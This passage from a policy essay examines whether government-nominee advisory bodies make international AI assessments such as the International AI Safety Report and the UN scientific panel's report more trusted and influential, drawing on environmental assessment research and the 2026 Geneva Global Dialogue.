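But the missing summary may not have caused the trouble at the Assembly, since the same disagreements could explain both. A government that objects to a fossil fuel phase-out in a summary has the same reason to keep the report out of UNEP's strategy. If delegates had agreed on a summary by removing everything that Saudi Arabia and the United States disliked, the Assembly might have endorsed it easily, but the endorsement would not have covered the disputed findings. Even that agreement may not have been possible, given how much of the report the United States rejected.

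The governments that accepted the findings have the best reason to complain. Because approval required consensus, they couldn't adopt the summary without the objectors, and no joint document on the findings recorded their support. The Ministerial Declaration welcomed the report's launch but doesn't commit anyone to any of the report's conclusions.

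## Whether advisory bodies make assessments more trusted and more used

Research on environmental assessments gives good reason to think that the way organisers run an assessment affects how much people use it. There is much less evidence that having a committee of government nominees affects use. The record in AI is short, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both main bodies, so it is hard to separate the effect of their rules from the effect of his reputation.

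### The studies behind credibility, legitimacy and relevance

The best-known research comes from a programme that compared environmental assessments over several years. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) reports that the researchers first expected influence to depend mainly on what a report contained and on the links between its authors and its users. After a first round of case studies, they came to think that influence came from the whole process in which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued and learned from each other, both before and after publication.

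Clark and colleagues concluded that even an assessment with enough credibility, legitimacy and relevance might have no effect. They treat these qualities as judgements that each audience makes for itself, so the same report can seem fair to one government and biased to another. They define influence broadly, to include changes in policy, in who takes part in a debate, and in what participants believe and how they describe the problem.

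Some of the nine case studies in the final version of the research support giving users a part in the work. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned, and traced the differences to how the organisers had carried out each step, from collecting data to writing the final report. David Cash found that information about an American aquifer changed farmers' water use only where the right relationships connected scientists, officials and farmers. Frank Biermann asked why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in developed countries, and examined the role of geographic representation.

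Other cases point to different causes. Wendy Torrance studied why a 1985 climate assessment, prepared at Villach in Austria, transformed the debate when earlier ones had not. Stacy VanDeveer studied the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe. Both attributed much of this influence to changes in politics rather than in the assessments. Noelle Eckley Selin's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that broad representation is essential, because assessments of long-lasting pollutants that concentrated on Europe and North America still had a significant influence on worldwide negotiations.

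The remaining cases covered talks on biosafety, rainfall forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe, and projections of sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii. The sea-level projections had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed to more gradual changes in both states. Two or three years may therefore be too soon to judge the AI reports.

Clark and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their method. They chose cases for variety, to explore propositions, and left the testing to later researchers. The reasoning may also be circular, because an official who has already used a report has a motive to describe it as fair and relevant.

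Later writers often rely on *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, the 2003 article by Cash and others, but they disagree about how much evidence it contains. Gopinathan and colleagues describe a comparison of four cases, while *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings, refers to more than 30 case studies. The two figures may be counts of different things.

When Gopinathan and colleagues applied the framework to the World Health Organization, they also replaced "credibility" with "quality", because they wanted standards for judging advice that did not depend on outsiders' impressions. The distinction matters for advisory bodies because a committee of government nominees could make a report look fairer without making it more accurate, or could correct several errors without anyone outside noticing.

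### Evidence on government nominees

Theory gives some reason to expect that advisory bodies affect how much assessments are trusted and used. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that an institution's rules on who takes part and on the scope of the work help determine whether an assessment is credible, legitimate and relevant enough. But none of the nine case studies, as their editors describe them, compares similar assessments with and without a body of government nominees.

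Senior staff at the World Health Organization told Gopinathan and colleagues in interviews that they sometimes set up expert committees for strategic as well as technical reasons, such as building consensus behind a political message. They wanted to involve people with the power to act on the advice, but also to protect the scientists from them. The interviews are useful evidence of what organisers believe but weaker evidence of what governments do, because the researchers spoke to the people who convene committees rather than the ministries that receive their reports.

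Studies of approval have a similar gap. For instance, the comparison of drafts with approved climate summaries measured changes in the text but did not measure whether officials trusted it more afterwards.

Researchers could test the question more directly by showing officials in many countries the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities" and varying only the description of its source. One group would read that independent scientists wrote it, another that government nominees had commented on it, and a third that governments had approved it. The researchers would ask the officials whether they believed the sentence and whether they would put it in a briefing for their minister. This experiment would measure the effect of the description, but not the effect of what nominees learn by taking part, which Clark and colleagues considered an important source of influence.

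The alternative is to follow real countries over time. Australia, the Philippines and the United States have each had no nominee for the International AI Safety Report at some point, but three countries are too few for a reliable comparison, and the American government's attitude to AI safety had changed for other reasons.

### What the International AI Safety Report has influenced

The UN panel is the clearest user of the International AI Safety Report. It drew on the report's synthesis of risks and took up one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Bengio used the phrase when he presented the UN panel's report to journalists. Findings from the Safety Report can thus reach governments that have no nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel.

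Some evidence suggests that the report has also affected which risks officials discuss. In July 2026 the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of closed meetings on AI policy, reviewed that summer's summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. Both reports cover job losses, biological threats and effects on people's autonomy. The participants were well placed to notice such a change, but their remarks are anonymous and they could not know what officials would have discussed without the reports.

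Some governments, such as Australia's, have publicised the report on their websites, and ministers have discussed it with the scientists. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* describes a session on the newly released report where Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and Bengio called for international cooperation and shared standards. The speakers wanted to find ways to turn the evidence into practical tools and regulations, which suggests that much of that work had not yet been done.

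Citations in laws and summit statements can overstate or understate how much an assessment is used. A government may cite the report to support a decision it had already made, or act on a finding that reached the minister through a briefing that listed no sources. Better evidence would be documents showing that officials changed a policy because of a particular finding.

Even a reliable count of citations would not show whether having a nominee makes a government use the report more. Countries that already care about AI safety are more likely both to send an active nominee and to read the report. Singapore's minister, Teo, for example, also spoke at a UN session on the launch of the scientific panel, according to Digital Watch. A minister who follows both bodies this closely would probably have read the International AI Safety Report even if it had no advisory panel.

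### How governments received the UN panel's report in Geneva

The UN panel had a guaranteed audience for its first report even without an advisory body. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the July 2026 Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Secretary-General António Guterres immediately used the report. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he drew three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared sense of truth. He then set out policies that the panel had not recommended, including safety tests for any AI system that children can reach. The panel's co-chairs wanted this division of labour.

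The European Union gave the panel the warmest support. In its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it attached "particular importance" to the panel's work and called the panel's full independence critical. It also asked for rigorous, peer-reviewed evidence. The panel had not clearly met that standard, since it reported no outside review of its draft.

Most of the other governments that spoke around the same time did not mention the panel. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second afternoon, the first eight government statements are from Germany, the EU, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda, and only the EU's mentions the panel. Germany is one of the panel's donors, but its minister named older work by the OECD, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union as the foundations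 of the discussion. He also associated himself with the EU's statement.

None of the eight speeches mentioned the International AI Safety Report, although the EU, Chile and Rwanda have all nominated people to its Expert Advisory Panel. Eight short speeches are too few to represent 163 delegations, and ministers use such speeches mainly to describe what their own countries are doing. The UN panel had also published its report only five days before the meeting, which left little time to revise the speeches.

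The United States took part at working level. Tanner and colleagues write that the American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. They describe the overall verdict at the July forum as mixed but broadly constructive. Some participants thought the panel's report had helped the UN extend its discussion beyond capacity-building (helping countries develop the skills and institutions they need) to include safety and security. Others found the Dialogue too abstract.

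The outcome of the Dialogue matches the panel's report in at least one respect. The panel found that countries are divided by their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. The summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, calls for helping developing countries shape and govern AI, not just use it. The panel may not be the reason for this match, because governments had already ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The panel may instead have given governments better arguments for something they already wanted.

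### Three ways an advisory body could help

Nominees might spread an assessment's findings at home, since someone who has commented on a draft can explain it to colleagues, defend it and point out the pages that matter to a particular ministry. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, a study of regional centres that supply satellite data, reports a similar pattern among local partners, who often became champions of the scientific methods and found national or regional money to keep the services running after foreign donors left. But those partners worked with the data continually, whereas a nominee may attend only two meetings and read one or two drafts.

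Experts who write a report can also bring its findings to audiences in their own countries, sometimes along with a national message. In Geneva, Song Haitao, a UN panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the panel's work on management, governance and reliability. The Xinhua reporters Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, write that he said developing countries lack the capacity to test and audit AI, and that China was systematically helping them through the UN. The finding may well have reached more Chinese readers because a Chinese expert presented it, but it came with praise for their government's policy.

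Countries might also trust a report more if they feel represented. At the UN panel's launch, a Filipino-Canadian journalist told the co-chairs, a Canadian and a Filipina, partly as a joke, "This is the most represented I've ever felt in a panel before", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats, officials and experts, records that participants welcomed the large share of panel members from developing regions. In both examples, people felt represented by the panel members who write the report, not by government nominees. An advisory body would have to add to this sense of representation, perhaps by assuring officials that their government had been consulted.

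The third benefit is early warning of objections. If a nominee tells the writers that her ministry will reject "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities" because it ignores recent improvements, they can add the missing evidence or prepare an answer. Writers who draft climate summaries already use governments' written comments this way. But the value of the warning depends on how well the nominee knows her government's position. The advisory group for the latest Global Environment Outlook did not protect the report from the last-day American objections.

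A senior official is best placed to promote the findings and predict objections, while a respected independent scientist may do more to convince the public that the process was fair. Governments that can name only one person to the Expert Advisory Panel have to choose between these benefits.

### Other explanations for the attention

Bengio's reputation may explain much of the attention both AI reports receive. He is among the most famous researchers in the field, and ministers would probably listen to him without any advisory panel. The UN panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, won the Nobel Peace Prize and has long experience of speaking to the public. A change of chair at either body would show more about the value of its procedures than another year under the same people.

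Timing is another likely cause. Organisers have released the reports shortly before large international meetings, when officials need material for speeches and journalists need stories. The news in 2026 also helped. At the launch, a journalist asked about advanced Anthropic models that the US government had just allowed back into use. A few days later in Geneva, Ressa described how an AI model had recently found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Governments wanted guidance on AI that summer, regardless of who provided it. Torrance and VanDeveer similarly found that political changes had created an audience for environmental assessments.

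Media coverage can also bypass official channels. Ressa told the launch that if governments did not act, the facts would have to go to their citizens. A minister who responds to a worried public may be using the report without having heard from the country's nominee. Clark and colleagues suggested, more tentatively, that an assessment's influence also depends on how much other information competes with it. Companies, think tanks and safety institutes publish on AI every week, so a report that carries the UN's name or the backing of 30 governments may get noticed for that reason. In that case, the list of nominating countries would help the report get noticed even if the nominees' comments had not changed it.

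### A seat for countries with few AI researchers

Formal inclusion can give a country standing without giving it much influence. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel have equal rights to comment, but some have less help reviewing drafts. A British or Chinese nominee can ask specialists in several fields to check a chapter. A nominee from a country with a handful of AI researchers may have to read the whole draft alone, and will find it harder to challenge a claim about the behaviour of systems that nobody in their country can test.

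The United Nations Foundation summary puts Africa's share of AI research at around 2 percent. Ressa told ministers in Geneva that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems themselves. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue, said "effective participation requires much more than just being here in a room", and listed skills, infrastructure, money and institutions among the requirements. The UN says the panel supports equitable participation by giving its assessments to all member states at the same time, but a long technical report is more useful to a ministry that has staff to analyse it.

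In the worst case, the seat benefits the organisers more than the country. They can call the report international, while a government that had no practical chance to change it becomes associated with its conclusions. A token seat could also confirm a government's suspicion of information produced by other states. Clark and colleagues note that international relations scholars have long expected such suspicion, especially when powerful states might use the information to manipulate weaker ones.

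Yet a seat without much influence on the text can still be useful. The nominee sees the draft before most people do, meets the writers and can ask what a finding means for a country that buys all its AI from abroad. An official may learn enough to question a supplier's safety claims, even if none of her wording enters the report. Clark and colleagues similarly concluded that assessments become more influential when organisers help people to contribute to them and understand the results.

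The choice of topics may matter more to these governments than a seat on an advisory body. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", and the Maldives wanted to know whether AI could bring distant islands the same public services as the capital. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had a narrower scope, so a nominee could comment on every page and still find little that answered either government's main questions.
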